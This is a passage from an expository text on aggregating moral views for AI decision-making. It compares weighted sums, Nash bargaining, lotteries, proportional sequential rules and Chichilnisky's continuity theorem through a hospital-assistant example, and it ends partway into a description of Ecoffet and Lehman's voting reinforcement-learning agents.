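An aggregation rule has *continuity* if a small enough change in its inputs changes the outcome only a little. For example, if a rule is continuous in weights at *p* = 0.4, keeping *p* close enough to 0.4 keeps each option's probability within one percentage point of its value at 0.4. The same must be true for any other margin above zero, however small. Continuity in scores is the same property when the weights stay fixed and a party's scores change.

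A rule can be continuous in the parties' weights but not in their scores. The weighted draw is continuous in weights because it follows party 1's favourite with probability *p* and party 2's favourite otherwise. But suppose party 1, which wants the relatives to get the diagnosis at once (option A), slowly warms to the compromise (option B). When its score for B rises just above its score for A, its whole share of the draw moves from A to B. If *p* is 0.6, that small change in party 1's opinion makes party 2's average score jump from 0.4 to 0.82.

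*Sensitivity* is how far the outcome moves for a given change in weights or scores. A continuous rule can be extremely sensitive. For example, an assistant might follow A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1000(*p* − 0.5))) and otherwise follow C, which means waiting for the patient's consent. This is a steep version of the S-shaped curve that developers use when they train language models on human comparisons. Raising *p* from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the chance of A from 0.005% to 99.995%, which is practically a jump for the families.

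The weighted sum can be just as sensitive to a very small weight. Davis (2025), in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, imagines someone with 10% credence in contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject it. The person also gives 0.1% credence to a version with the same verdicts but 100,000 times the stakes. The amplified version then has 1,000 times as much influence on the sum as the ordinary one.

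### A rule that picks one option has to jump

Suppose a rule always picks exactly one of finitely many options, never a lottery over them. If the rule is continuous, its choice at any weight must stay the same at all sufficiently close weights, because no other option is only slightly different from the chosen one.

If the answer changed as *p* rose from 0, there would be a weight *s* where the first unbroken stretch of identical answers ended. But by continuity, the answer at *s* is the same as the answers just below and just above it, so the stretch would continue past *s*. A continuous rule of this kind therefore never changes its answer, and it gives the same option when everyone holds party 1's view as when everyone holds party 2's. With more parties, the same argument works along the straight line between any two sets of weights.

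So a hospital that wants A when everybody favours A, and C when everybody favours C, must either accept a jump somewhere or allow intermediate outcomes. These could be lotteries or options that come in degrees, such as a budget to divide or a number of hours to wait before sending a message.

The verdict can still jump when intermediate options exist, though. In the earlier case of a donor torn between poverty relief and animal welfare, the money can be divided, but the weighted sum gives the whole budget to whichever cause has more weight, so the allocation jumps at *p* = 0.5. If each view's score is instead the square root of its cause's share, the allocation changes smoothly. Poverty relief gets 48% of the money when *p* is 0.49 and 52% when it is 0.51.

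### The hospital at every weight

The table shows how each rule behaves as *p*, the weight of the family-first party, rises from 0 to 1. The last column shows the largest change in party 1's average score when *p* moves by two percentage points. For the two plain Nash rows, the disagreement point is each party's worst outcome. The negotiated deals use the weighted Nash solution and start from the weighted draw.

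| Rule | What the assistant does as *p* rises | Largest effect of a two-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite-theory rule, Borda count, or a majority vote without deals | C below 0.5, A above | 1 |
| Weighted sum, with or without lotteries | C below 0.3, B from 0.3 to 0.7, A above | 0.7 |
| Nash solution without lotteries | B at every weight strictly between 0 and 1 | 0, except at the two ends, where it is 0.7 |
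| Nash solution with lotteries | C gives way gradually to B up to 0.3; B for certain up to 0.7; B gives way gradually to A | 0.05 |
| Proportional chances voting without deals | A with probability *p*, C otherwise | 0.02 |
| Proportional chances voting with a negotiated deal | A mix of C and B up to about 0.44; B for certain up to about 0.56; then a mix of B and A | 0.04 |
| The same deal, but the option with the most votes wins | C below about 0.26, B up to about 0.74, A above | 0.7 |

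B never wins outright under the Borda count. B's total is always 0, while A's is 4*p* − 2 and C's is 2 − 4*p*, so either A or C beats B at every weight except 0.5, where all three tie.

The weighted sum's verdict still jumps when lotteries are allowed. A lottery's total is an average of its options' totals, so it can never exceed the highest of them. When *p* is 0.7, A, B and every mixture of the two tie. As *p* rises past 0.7, the verdict switches from B to A.

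In the last row, the negotiators shift gradually from B to A, but the final majority step in Newberry and Ord's parliament makes the verdict switch all at once, at about 0.74.

The Nash solution with lotteries changes continuously with *p*, but at an uneven rate. Between 0.3 and 0.7 it stays the same. Above 0.7, each percentage point of weight adds 3.3 points to the chance of A, which is faster than in the weighted draw. The rate depends on how highly the parties score the compromise, B. If both scored it at 0.99, the Nash solution would be B for certain until *p* reached 0.99, and would then shift entirely to A over the last percentage point.

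### When a jump matters

Suppose the parties disagree only about whether to phone the relatives or write to them, and each scores its favourite method at 1 and the other at 0.98. The favourite-theory rule still switches abruptly from one method to the other at 0.5, but the switch hardly matters because it changes no party's score by more than 0.02.

Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, apply this distinction to automatic systems that share out scarce resources, such as space on an electricity grid. They require the system's ranking of outcomes to be continuous in the costs to each person. Noisy measurements can still make such a system switch back and forth near a tie, but the outcomes it switches between are almost equally good by its own measure. Without continuity, the same noise could make it switch between very different outcomes.

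The weighted sum passes this test in the hospital example. Its highest total changes smoothly with *p*, and A and B tie at *p* = 0.7, each with a total of 0.7. The favourite-theory rule fails the test. In an earlier example, party 1 scored options X and Y at 5 and 4, and party 2 scored them at 1 and 4. When party 1's weight passes 0.5, the rule switches its choice from Y to X, and the weighted total drops from about 4 to about 3.

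But "almost equally good" here means equally good for the parties taken together. When the weighted sum switches from B to A at 0.7, party 1 goes from 0.7 to 1 and party 2 goes from 0.7 to 0. These changes cancel out in the sum because party 1's weighted gain, 0.7 × 0.3, equals party 2's weighted loss, 0.3 × 0.7. A small change in a survey would then take away everything the members of party 2 had. This is a fault only if one rejects the sum's way of trading one party's loss against another's gain. If the weights are one person's credences, that person loses little by switching at a near tie, but if they are shares of people, some of those people lose a great deal.

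Conversely, what the AI does can change a lot while the average scores barely change. Suppose the parties have equal weight and both lower their scores for B from 0.51 to 0.49. The Nash solution changes from B for certain to a coin toss between A and C. Whichever way the coin lands, one party gets nothing, but each party's average only drops from 0.51 to 0.5. So the Nash solution is continuous in the parties' average scores, but not always in what the AI does.

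### Why the Nash solution moves smoothly

With lotteries, the pairs of average scores that the parties can get form a shape with no dents. If two pairs are possible, so is the pair halfway between them, because the assistant could toss a coin. The Nash rule looks for the point in this shape with the highest value of

*p* log(party 1's gain) + (1 − *p*) log(party 2's gain)

A logarithm is *strictly concave*, meaning its graph bends downwards everywhere. So the formula's value halfway between two different points is higher than the average of its values at those points. Two different points therefore can't tie for the highest value, because the point halfway between them would have a higher value.

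Because there is only one best point for each *p*, it can't jump as *p* changes. Suppose that as *p* approaches 0.8, the best point approaches somewhere other than the best point for 0.8. The formula changes smoothly with the weights and the gains, so this other point would be equally good at 0.8. There would then be two best points, which the previous step ruled out. The argument requires that both weights be above zero, that some outcome give every party a gain, and that the disagreement point not jump. Under the weighted sum, the best point can jump, because the sum uses the scores themselves, without any bend, and a whole edge of the shape can tie for best.

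Hall and colleagues report a result that makes the Nash rule hard to avoid for a designer who wants continuity but has no common unit for the parties' scores. Suppose there are at least three outcomes, and the group's ranking of any two depends only on how the parties score those two. Suppose too that the ranking is continuous, puts one outcome above another whenever every party does, and never changes when a party's scores are rescaled. Then one party must dictate the ranking. The way to avoid a dictator is to let the ranking also depend on a fixed benchmark that is worse for everyone than any available outcome. The rule is then the Nash product, measured from that benchmark. For owners of solar panels on an overloaded grid, Hall and colleagues suggest using the case in which the operator blocks all their power as the benchmark.

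### What a party with 1% of the weight can do

Without lotteries, the Nash solution is very stable, but for a bad reason. A gives party 2 no gain, so A's product is 0. Even with only 1% of the weight, party 2 in effect vetoes A, and B wins with 0.7.

The veto would still lead to B if B were a bad compromise, though the result seems tolerable here because B is a good one. If both parties scored B at 0.1, its product would be 0.1, which is still higher than 0. The 99% would get a tenth of what they could have had so that the 1% could get a tenth too.

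The veto also depends on party 2 gaining exactly zero from A. If party 2's score for A were 10⁻¹⁵, A's product would be about 0.708 and A would beat the original B. Nobody can measure moral views that finely, so a designer who uses the Nash rule without lotteries would do better to state whether small parties have a veto.

Lotteries mostly remove the problem. When *p* is 0.99, the Nash solution is a lottery with about a 97% chance of A and a 3% chance of B.

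Even with lotteries, a small party can get its way completely if the other side badly needs a deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out when this happens for two options. Suppose only A and C are available, party 1 prefers A and has 99% of the weight, party 2 prefers C, and failure to agree would mean shutting the assistant down. Party 2 considers a shutdown exactly as bad as A, while party 1 considers it worse than C by *D* times the gap between A and C. The chance of A is then 0.99 − 0.01*D*, or zero if that is negative, so it falls smoothly as *D* rises. Party 1 gets A 99% of the time if *D* is 0 and 49% of the time if *D* is 50. If *D* is 100, the assistant always follows C, even though party 2 has only 1% of the weight.

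### The price of smooth verdicts

A smooth rule sometimes acts on a view that few people hold. If *p* is 0.99, the weighted draw applies C to about 10 families in every 1,000, against the wishes of 99% of the stakeholders. The draw responds to opinion more evenly than any other rule in the table, but it never uses the compromise, B, even when *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7 and both parties would do better if B were certain. The Nash solution with lotteries avoids this waste.

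Lotteries also make the assistant unpredictable. Under the Nash solution with *p* at 0.8, the assistant sends the diagnosis at once to one family in three and tells the others only that a result is in. Two families whose situations are the same in every relevant way could get different treatment. A nurse could not tell them in advance what to expect, and could explain the difference afterwards only by saying that the assistant had drawn lots.

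The hospital could instead draw a policy once a year and apply it to everyone. That would treat families alike, but it would bring back much of the risk of large swings that a smooth rule was meant to prevent. Although a small shift in opinion would change only the chance of each policy, the policy could still swing from year to year even if opinion stayed the same.

Dividing an option, when possible, is better than drawing lots. A donor who splits a budget 60–40 gives both causes something every time. The hospital might vary how long the assistant waits before writing to the relatives. But many moral disagreements are about choices that can't be divided, such as whether a message contains the diagnosis.

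There are also good reasons to want a verdict that stays the same over a wide range of opinion: staff can learn it, families can rely on it, and nobody gains much by trying to sway the survey result. In the Jeddah survey, about 41% of patients and relatives thought a family member should hear bad news first. With a sampling error of seven points either way, *p* could be from 0.34 to 0.48. The favourite-theory rule gives C throughout that range, but its verdict changes at 0.5, close to the upper end. The weighted sum and the Nash solution both give B throughout, and their nearest change is at 0.3.

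For this hospital, how far away the weighted sum's jumps are matters more than whether they exist. A designer can work out that distance before choosing a rule and check it again after each survey. If opinion drifts towards a jump, the hospital could require a margin before it changes policy. For example, the assistant could switch from B to A only when A's weighted total is higher by 0.05, which happens when *p* is 0.75, and return to B only when B's total is higher by the same amount, when *p* is 0.65. This stops a noisy survey from flipping the policy back and forth. The drawback is that when *p* is between 0.65 and 0.75, the policy depends on what the hospital did before.

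### Chichilnisky's theorem

So far the parties' views have mostly stayed fixed while their weights changed. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky asked whether a rule can respond smoothly when people change their views. Chichilnisky (1982), in *Social Aggregation Rules and Continuity*, proved that for a large class of preferences no rule has all of these properties:

- **Continuity.** A small change in people's preferences makes only a small change in the group's preference.
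- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference who holds which preference.
- **Unanimity.** If everyone has the same preference, the group has it too.

The theorem assumes that the options form a continuous space, that preferences over them are smooth, and that nobody is ever fully satisfied. It also leaves out how strongly people feel. For example, the hospital could vary how soon messages go out and how much detail they contain. These policies can be drawn on a map where east means sooner and north means more detail. In the simplest case, each stakeholder wants to move the policy in one compass direction, so each preference is a point on a circle, and the rule has to combine several points into one.

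Averaging the angles doesn't work because, as Lauwers (1999) points out in *Topological social choice*, the average jumps where the numbering of the angles restarts. Suppose angles are measured anticlockwise from due east. Two people at 1° and 359° both want to go almost exactly east, but the average of their angles is 180°, due west. If the second person turns one more degree, to 0°, the average becomes 0.5°, almost due east.

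Any other rule must fail too. For two people, the proof is short:

1. Keep the second person's direction fixed and turn the first person's once around the circle. A continuous rule's answer must return to where it began, so it has made some whole number of turns, *k*.
2. By anonymity, the answer also makes *k* turns if the second person turns and the first stays put.
3. If both turn together, the answer makes 2*k* turns. One can gradually change this joint turn into one person turning first and the other afterwards, and a whole number can't change gradually.
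4. By unanimity, when both turn together from the same direction, the answer turns exactly once. So 2*k* = 1, which is impossible for a whole number.

Dropping any one of the three conditions removes the impossibility. A rule that always goes north is continuous and anonymous, but it ignores unanimous wishes. Lauwers also describes a continuous rule for two people that respects unanimity but isn't anonymous. It follows the second person when the two nearly agree and the first when they want opposite things.

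The way out that gives up less is to limit which views the rule has to handle. Chichilnisky and Geoffrey Heal proved in 1983 that, under mild technical conditions, a rule with all three properties exists for every number of people exactly when the space of preferences is *contractible*. A space is contractible if one can shrink it continuously to a single point without leaving it. A disc is contractible, but a circle isn't, because it has a hole in the middle. If every stakeholder wants messages to be sooner and more detailed, and they disagree only about which matters more, their views cover a quarter of the circle. That quarter has no hole, and a rule that takes the median direction has all three properties.

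Accounting for how strongly people feel doesn't solve the problem by itself. Chichilnisky's *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences* shows that with finitely many options, the impossibility also holds for scores derived from choices between lotteries, like the scores in the hospital's table. But rules of the required kind exist when there are infinitely many options.

People who rank the hospital's three options can't change a ranking by a tiny amount. Fang (2026), in *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains*, replaces continuity with a condition that suits rankings with ties. If some people turn a strict preference into a tie, the group's ranking may lose strict preferences, but it may not gain or reverse any. With three options, the possible rankings again form a circle. Starting from A, B, C, a tie between B and C leads to A, C, B, and further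 ties lead through the other four strict rankings back to the start. Fang proves that no anonymous and unanimous rule can meet the new condition on this circle.

The proof excludes people who are indifferent between all the options. Including that ranking would fill the hole, but a group ranking that ties every option gives an AI no guidance. Fang also finds more useful ways to avoid the problem. One is for everyone to agree on the best and worst options and disagree only about those in between. Another is for the options to lie along a line, with each person liking options less the further they are from that person's favourite. The hospital's options fit this pattern if nobody ranks B last. Only four strict rankings are then possible, and they form a line with two ends instead of a circle. Fang constructs a rule that works in this case for three options. It is still unknown whether the absence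 of holes always guarantees a rule when the number of options is finite.

The Nash solution with lotteries avoids the theorem differently. It returns a lottery rather than a ranking, and the possible lotteries over A, B and C form a triangle with no hole.

How much the theorem should worry a designer depends on whether it is reasonable to demand continuity, which Lauwers describes as a controversial condition. When people choose between a few distinct candidates, two rankings are either the same or plainly different, so calling them close means little. When options and views vary by degrees, nobody can observe a preference exactly, so it makes sense to require that small errors not change the result much. A hospital survey mixes the two cases, because its rankings are distinct but its weights come from counts of people, which always contain some error.

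### A parliament with adjustable settings

The research group Rethink Priorities has tried several of these rules on larger problems. In its online Moral Parliament Tool, users give delegates to different worldviews, and the parliament divides a charity budget among up to 19 invented projects. A worldview's score for a project depends on whom the project helps, what kind of good it does, how risky it is, and its *scale*, meaning how much good it would probably do if it succeeded and one valued all its effects.

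One of the projects, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of threats to humanity's survival in order to get safety laws passed. Its default scale is more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project. With equal numbers of delegates for every worldview, it still does poorly under the weighted sum, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When Rethink Priorities made the fund's scale ten times larger, the weighted sum and Nash bargaining favoured it, but approval voting did not.

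The weighted sum responds this way partly because the tool assumes diminishing returns. By default, Rethink Priorities model the value of funding with square roots. If a project's score is its value multiplied by the square root of its funding, the weighted sum divides the money in proportion to the square of each project's weighted value. The split therefore changes continuously, but it is very sensitive to those values. If one project's weighted value becomes ten times larger, its funding relative to any other project's becomes 100 times larger.

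Approval voting reacts less because a delegate approves any division of the budget that passes a threshold, so a higher score matters only if it moves some division across that threshold. The favourite-theory rule may not react at all. If the largest party cares only about people alive now, no increase in the value of the distant future will change its choice.

Rethink Priorities also modelled effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. In a 2019 survey of the movement, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other views that judge acts by their consequences, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with duty-based ethics. Rethink Priorities gave two-thirds of the delegates to various kinds of utilitarianism and had the parliament divide money among nine projects, three each in global health and development, animal welfare,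 and the prevention of global catastrophes.

| Rule | How it divided the money |
|---|---|
| Favourite-theory rule | Strongly favoured preventing catastrophes |
| Weighted sum | Shrimp welfare and AI safety |
| Ranked choice voting | Everything to shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Spread across all three areas, with little for the usual global health projects |
| Each worldview spends its own share, or Nash bargaining from those shares | The widest spread of all |

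The last two methods gave nearly the same result because the worldviews found few deals that suited all of them.

Davis, Rethink Priorities' chief executive, used the tool to test several sets of weights, including equal weights for every worldview and equal weights for only those that judge acts by their consequences. With the same moral views and facts, changing the method could send at least 75% of the money, and sometimes nearly all of it, to any one of the three cause areas. Davis concludes that the method may matter more than the moral theories, particularly for someone who gives a little credence to each of many theories.

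The tool's design exaggerates this somewhat. Its Borda count and ranked choice voting rank single projects rather than ways of dividing the budget, so they always give the whole budget to one project. Rethink Priorities also invented the projects to bring out differences between worldviews, and had trouble agreeing on the numbers. But the weighted sum and Nash bargaining both choose among ways of dividing the budget, and they still gave very different results for the survey-based parliament.

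Davis then added a tenth project, on reducing the cruellest methods of pest control. When only the worldviews that judge acts by their consequences were included, this changed the Borda count's result substantially and the other methods' results slightly. Davis chose to show this case because it is relevant to many effective altruists, and suspects that other changes to the list of projects could have bigger effects. The large change in the Borda result is unsurprising, because an extra project changes how many points separate the others in each worldview's ranking. The tool gives the Borda winner the entire budget, so a small change in points can move all the money.

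## What besides opinion can change the verdict?

In Davis's test, adding one project to the list substantially changed the Borda count's result, even though each worldview's opinions and delegates stayed the same. The results of other rules also depend on how the decision is set up, including which options are listed and whether the parties settle two choices together or one at a time.

### A proposal nobody would fund

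In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's earlier example, the grant-maker gives equal weight to a view on which all sentient animals matter and a view on which only humans do. Adding a grant application to inject rats with random chemicals changes the Nash solution from the disease project to cash transfers, because it lowers the disagreement point. Adding it also changes the result of a weighted sum that scales each view's scores from 0 to 1.

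| Grant | Scores (all animals, humans only) | Total without the rat proposal | Total with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10, 10 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Disease eradication | 15, 9 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Injecting rats | −50, 0 | – | 0 |

At first, the all-animals view's scores run from 10 to 20, so its five-point preference for the disease project over cash transfers is half its range. The rat proposal widens that range to 70 points, so the same preference is now only a fourteenth of it. The humans-only view's one-point preference for cash transfers is still a tenth of its range, so cash transfers win. The all-animals view has lost influence over the other grants because someone proposed a grant it scores very low.

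Equalising the variance instead of the range causes the same switch. A sum with a fixed exchange rate doesn't have this problem. If a point is worth the same on both views, the disease project averages 12 and the other two serious proposals average 10, whether or not anyone applies to inject rats.

The earlier repair to the disagreement point was to ignore *dominated* options (those on which some other option is a Pareto improvement). The same repair works for the normalised sum. If Abdullah measures each view's range over only the three serious proposals, the totals return to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore judge the two approaches about equally good in this respect.

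The loophole is also the same. If Abdullah also counts the undominated proposal that combined cash transfers with rat research, cash transfers win again, by 0.92 to 0.91.

One could set the scales using all possible options instead of only the available ones. Gustafsson objects that some theories have no best possible option. Total utilitarianism, for example, has none because one can always imagine an option with more happiness. A designer could instead choose a finite list of typical decisions and use it to set the scales once. The list would be a convention, but an applicant couldn't change it by submitting a proposal.

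Variance normalisation is also sensitive to duplicates. Suppose the hospital lists option C, waiting for the patient's consent, as two options because staff could either phone or write, and each camp gives both versions the same score. This changes the spread of each camp's scores, and the weight on party 1 at which the sum switches from B to A rises from 0.7 to about 0.714. If its weight is 0.71, listing C twice therefore changes the verdict from A to B. Near-duplicate answers cause a related problem when language models are trained on human comparisons.

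An AI often draws up its own list of options. When it does, its designer has to check how it makes the list as carefully as how it combines the parties' views.

### One decision or two?

The earlier example of trading votes across two decisions comes from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's case of Jenny, who gives equal weight to utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and where to donate. The compromise, letting two die and funding work against human extinction, scores 9 on both theories, and the opposite package scores −9 on both. The best package under either theory scores 10 on that theory and −10 on the other.

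Suppose Jenny applies the Nash rule to each decision separately, starting from each theory's worse option. The theories rank the two options in each decision in opposite orders, so she tosses a coin for each decision. All four packages are then equally likely, and the average value is 0 under both theories.

If she treats the two decisions as one, each theory's worst undominated package scores −10. The compromise gives each theory a gain of 19 from that baseline. Each theory's favourite package gives the other no gain, so its Nash product is 0. The Nash solution is to choose the compromise with certainty, and it would be the same for any weight on utilitarianism between 0.05 and 0.95. Each theory scores 9 points more than with the coins, although neither the theories nor their weights have changed.

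The weighted sum chooses the compromise either way. We can split each package's score into a part for each decision:

| Choice | Utilitarianism | Common-sense morality | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one | 0.5 | −9.5 | −4.5 |
| Let two die | −0.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Donate to extinction work | 9.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Donate locally | −9.5 | 0.5 | −4.5 |

Letting two die and funding the extinction work are the best choices when the decisions are made separately, and the package that combines them also has the highest total, 9. The same is true for any number of decisions if each party's score for a package is the sum of its scores for the parts. The package's weighted total is then the sum of the parts' weighted totals, so choosing the highest-scoring option in each decision also produces the highest-scoring package.

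But the sum needs fixed units to do this. Suppose Jenny rescales the scores from 0 to 1 separately for each decision. Utilitarianism's one-point gap between killing and letting die then counts as much as common-sense morality's 19-point gap. If utilitarianism has a weight of 0.51, it wins both decisions, so Jenny kills one person and funds the extinction work. If she had rescaled the scores once, over the four packages, she would have chosen the compromise. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that normalised sums share this problem with bargaining.

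Gustafsson argues that the difficulty is general. In the earlier example, a person expects a new argument to favour one of two theories, and will then choose between a steady option and a partisan one. Without a common unit, the person can say only that the theories disagree and that one is likelier, so it is hard to justify not following the likelier one. The favourite-option rule, the Borda count and both kinds of normalised sum pick the partisan option. Always doing so averages 3.4 by each theory's standards, while always picking the steady option averages 4. The Nash solution, starting from the worse option on each theory, picks the partisan option 60% of the time and averages 3.64, which is also worse than always picking the steady option.

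Some of these rules would do better if the person compared whole plans at the start and then stuck to one. Gustafsson rejects this because later choices would depend on options that were no longer available, and because the person would have to ignore new moral evidence. These objections are serious for one person trying to find the truth, but they seem weaker for a hospital, whose stakeholders may reasonably expect it to keep to a policy they agreed on.

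### Many small decisions

A hospital assistant may send thousands of messages a week, and its parties can't negotiate over all of them at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any smaller bundle of decisions would be arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can decide now both whom to save and where to donate, so she should bundle the two. Nobody can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of their life, so the bundle doesn't have to cover that much.

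This answer is principled for a person but awkward for an AI, because two assistants with the same parties, weights and scores could act differently if only one had enough computing power to consider larger plans. The hospital would also have to revisit its compromises whenever it bought faster hardware.

Another approach is to strike one large bargain over the decisions the assistant expects to face, and use it to set a fixed multiplier for each party's scores. At the Nash solution, raising party i's score slightly increases the logarithm of the Nash product by pᵢ/gᵢ per point, where pᵢ is the party's weight and gᵢ is its gain over the disagreement point. Party i's multiplier is pᵢ/gᵢ. No available package can have a higher weighted total than the Nash solution, because mixing in a small chance of that package would then raise the Nash product, which the solution already maximizes. If the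 decisions are independent, the assistant can make each one by choosing the option with the highest weighted total.

For Jenny, the price is 0.5/19 for both theories, so she reaches the compromise even if she makes the decisions on different days. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) draws the general distinction between procedures that produce one collective scoring rule and apply it repeatedly and those that aggregate preferences anew for each decision.

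Fixed weights don't always determine what the assistant should do. In the hospital example with *p* at 0.8, the Nash solution was a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B. With weights of 1 and about 0.43, A and B both total 1, so the weighted sum doesn't determine how often to choose each. The weights also depend on a forecast. If an unexpected decision has a million times the usual stakes for one party, that party will dominate the decision under the old weights, and the assistant will be as fanatical as it would be with any other weighted sum.

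A designer who can't forecast the decisions could instead track how often each group gets its way. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study rules under which a group with 40% of the voters should get its way in at least 40% of decisions if its members always agree. They suggest that such rules could simulate the bargaining in a moral parliament.

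One of these rules, Sequential Phragmén, can be applied without knowing future decisions. Each decision adds one unit of load, divided among the people who approve of the chosen option. The rule picks the option whose supporters would have the lowest average load afterwards, including load from earlier decisions. If 60 stakeholders approve only A and 40 approve only C, the assistant chooses A in three of every five decisions and C in the other two, without drawing lots. If everyone also approves B, B wins every time because its load is divided among all 100 people.

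The account records how many decisions each party has won, but not how much each decision mattered. Suppose Jenny's two theories approve only their favourite option in each decision. The first decision is a tie. If utilitarianism wins the tie, common-sense morality wins the second decision, so Jenny kills one person and donates locally, which scores −9 on both theories. If common-sense morality wins the tie, she gets the compromise, which scores 9 on both.

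Chandak and colleagues tested their rules on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should injure when it could not avoid everyone. For each of 197 countries, they trained a model of its preferences, then had the models vote in 100 rounds on options chosen to produce disagreement. In 84% of rounds, the most popular option was also the one chosen by a single model trained on equal samples from every country. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly and left the least satisfied quarter of countries better off. Training one model on balanced data therefore did not give minorities a proportional say.

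### Voting on two options at a time

Majority votes on pairs of options can contradict one another. Newberry and Ord illustrate this with three equally weighted theories. In the hospital, the parties might be three equal camps that disagree about how staff should contact relatives:

| Method | Camp 1 | Camp 2 | Camp 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Best | Worst | Second |
| Letter | Second | Best | Worst |
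| Visit | Worst | Second | Best |

Phoning beats writing by two camps to one, writing beats visiting, and visiting beats phoning. This is a *Condorcet cycle*. If the hospital holds a vote between two methods and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order can choose the result.

A cycle can also leave every camp worse off. Suppose each camp scores its best method at 1, its second at 0.5 and its worst at 0, and the hospital's staff currently phone. The camps vote to replace phone calls with visits, and later to replace visits with letters. Someone then proposes returning to phone calls, but on a crackly line that lowers every camp's score for them by 0.1. Camps 1 and 3 still prefer this to letters, so it passes. All three votes passed with a two-thirds majority, but every camp scores the result 0.1 lower than the original phone line.

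Economists call such a loop a money pump because a trader could charge a small fee at each step. *In defence of my favourite theory* (Gustafsson and Torpman, 2014) argues that the favourite-theory rule's main rivals either fall into moral versions of the money pump or need a common unit. The weighted sum avoids cycles if it uses fixed scores, because an option's total doesn't depend on which option it is compared with. But if the hospital rescales the scores for every pair, the gap between the two options becomes equally large for each camp, so the majority always wins and the cycle returns.

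Newberry and Ord see a dilemma in how many decisions the moral parliament should take at once. If it takes narrow decisions one at a time, it can choose a sequence that is worse on every theory than another available one, because delegates can't concede a decision that hardly matters to them in exchange for getting their way on a later one that does. Bundling decisions reduces this problem, and deciding everything at once removes it, but then nobody could work out what the parliament would decide. They suggest using common sense to choose the motions, which keeps the work manageable but still allows bad sequences.

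They consider cycles almost unavoidable for an approach that isn't fanatical. A theory gains no extra delegates by implying that a decision has enormous stakes. For the same reason, a parliament that considers one decision at a time can't account for a theory really having more at stake than usual. They cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's result that, under uncertainty about facts, every approach must be fanatical, be too timid about small chances of huge benefits, or make choices that don't fit into a consistent ranking. Cycles aren't strictly necessary, because a timid rule could avoid both them and fanaticism.

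### Splitting a party in two

One party can also be described as two parties with identical scores that share its weight. This can change the favourite-theory rule's verdict, as the earlier grouping examples showed. It doesn't affect the weighted sum, the favourite-option rule or the Borda count, because each adds up the weights of the parties that support an option. It doesn't affect a parliament either if the delegates vote as individuals.

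Splitting a party doesn't change the weighted Nash solution either. Suppose a party with weight *p* gains *g*(x) from option x and splits into two parties with weights *a* and *b*, where *a* + *b* = *p*. Together they contribute *g*(x)^*a* × *g*(x)^*b* = *g*(x)^*p* to the product, just as the old party did, as long as both keep its disagreement score. They do, whether bargaining starts from the worst outcomes, the present arrangement or the weighted draw, in which their shared favourite keeps its combined chance of *p*. Every option and lottery therefore has the same product as before.

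The proof fails for the unweighted Nash product, which Kaczmarek and colleagues use. In the earlier example, a theory that favours births had 80% of the money and made a deal with one that opposes them. The deal spent about 56% of the total on fertility treatment and the rest on malaria nets. If the first theory is split into two identical theories with 40% each, the outcome without a deal stays the same, but the product counts their gain twice, so the deal spends about 60% on fertility treatment. Kaczmarek and colleagues treat the choice between the weighted and unweighted versions as unimportant for their purposes, but the unweighted version lets a donor change the deal by listing the same theory under two names.

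## What happened when these rules were built into artificial agents?

In early work first posted in 2020, Ecoffet and Lehman built two aggregation rules into simple agents that learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, gets a numerical reward for each, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher rewards. Their agents use a separate set of scores for each moral theory instead of the usual single reward, and a voting rule picks the action at every step.

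### Voting at every step

*Nash voting* gives each theory the same budget of votes for a whole run of the task. At each step, theory i casts a vote vᵢ(a) for or against every available action a, and the agent takes the action with the highest total

p₁v₁(a) + p₂v₂(a) + … + pₙvₙ(a)

A vote uses up as much of the budget as its size, so a vote of 3 or −3 uses three units. Each theory has its own neural network, which casts its votes and trains in competition with the others to get the highest total score for that theory. Nash voting is named after the *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which no player would gain by changing only its own strategy. Unlike the Nash bargaining solution, it doesn't multiply the parties' gains, and the networks don't reach an agreement.

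The budgets are equal because budgets in proportion to weight would bring back the problem of splitting a party. Suppose casting n votes uses n² of a theory's budget. A theory with a budget of 0.4 can cast √0.4, or about 0.63 votes, and loses to a theory with a budget of 0.6, which can cast 0.77. If the first theory splits into two identical halves with budgets of 0.2, they can cast 0.45 votes each, or 0.89 in total, and win.

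*Variance voting* leaves no room for tactics, because the program calculates the votes from the scores. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total score theory i can expect if the agent takes action a in situation s and follows the joint policy afterwards, and let μᵢ(s) be the average of these scores over the k available actions. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

Σᵢ pᵢ × (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

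where σᵢ² is the average, over the situations the agent meets, of

(1/k) × Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))²

This is a weighted sum with the variance normalisation that MacAskill and colleagues favour. Each theory has one σᵢ for the whole task, so it has more influence on decisions where the stakes, according to that theory, are higher than usual.

### Runaway trolleys

Ecoffet and Lehman tested both rules on small grids where a runaway trolley will hit people unless the agent intervenes. The number of people in its path ranges from 1 to 10. The utilitarian score counts everyone harmed. The duty-based score counts only harm that the agent causes, with a heavier penalty for pushing someone.

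| Problem | Act | Utilitarian score | Duty-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Do nothing, so the trolley hits X people | −X | 0 |
| Classic | Divert the trolley towards one person | −1 | −1 |
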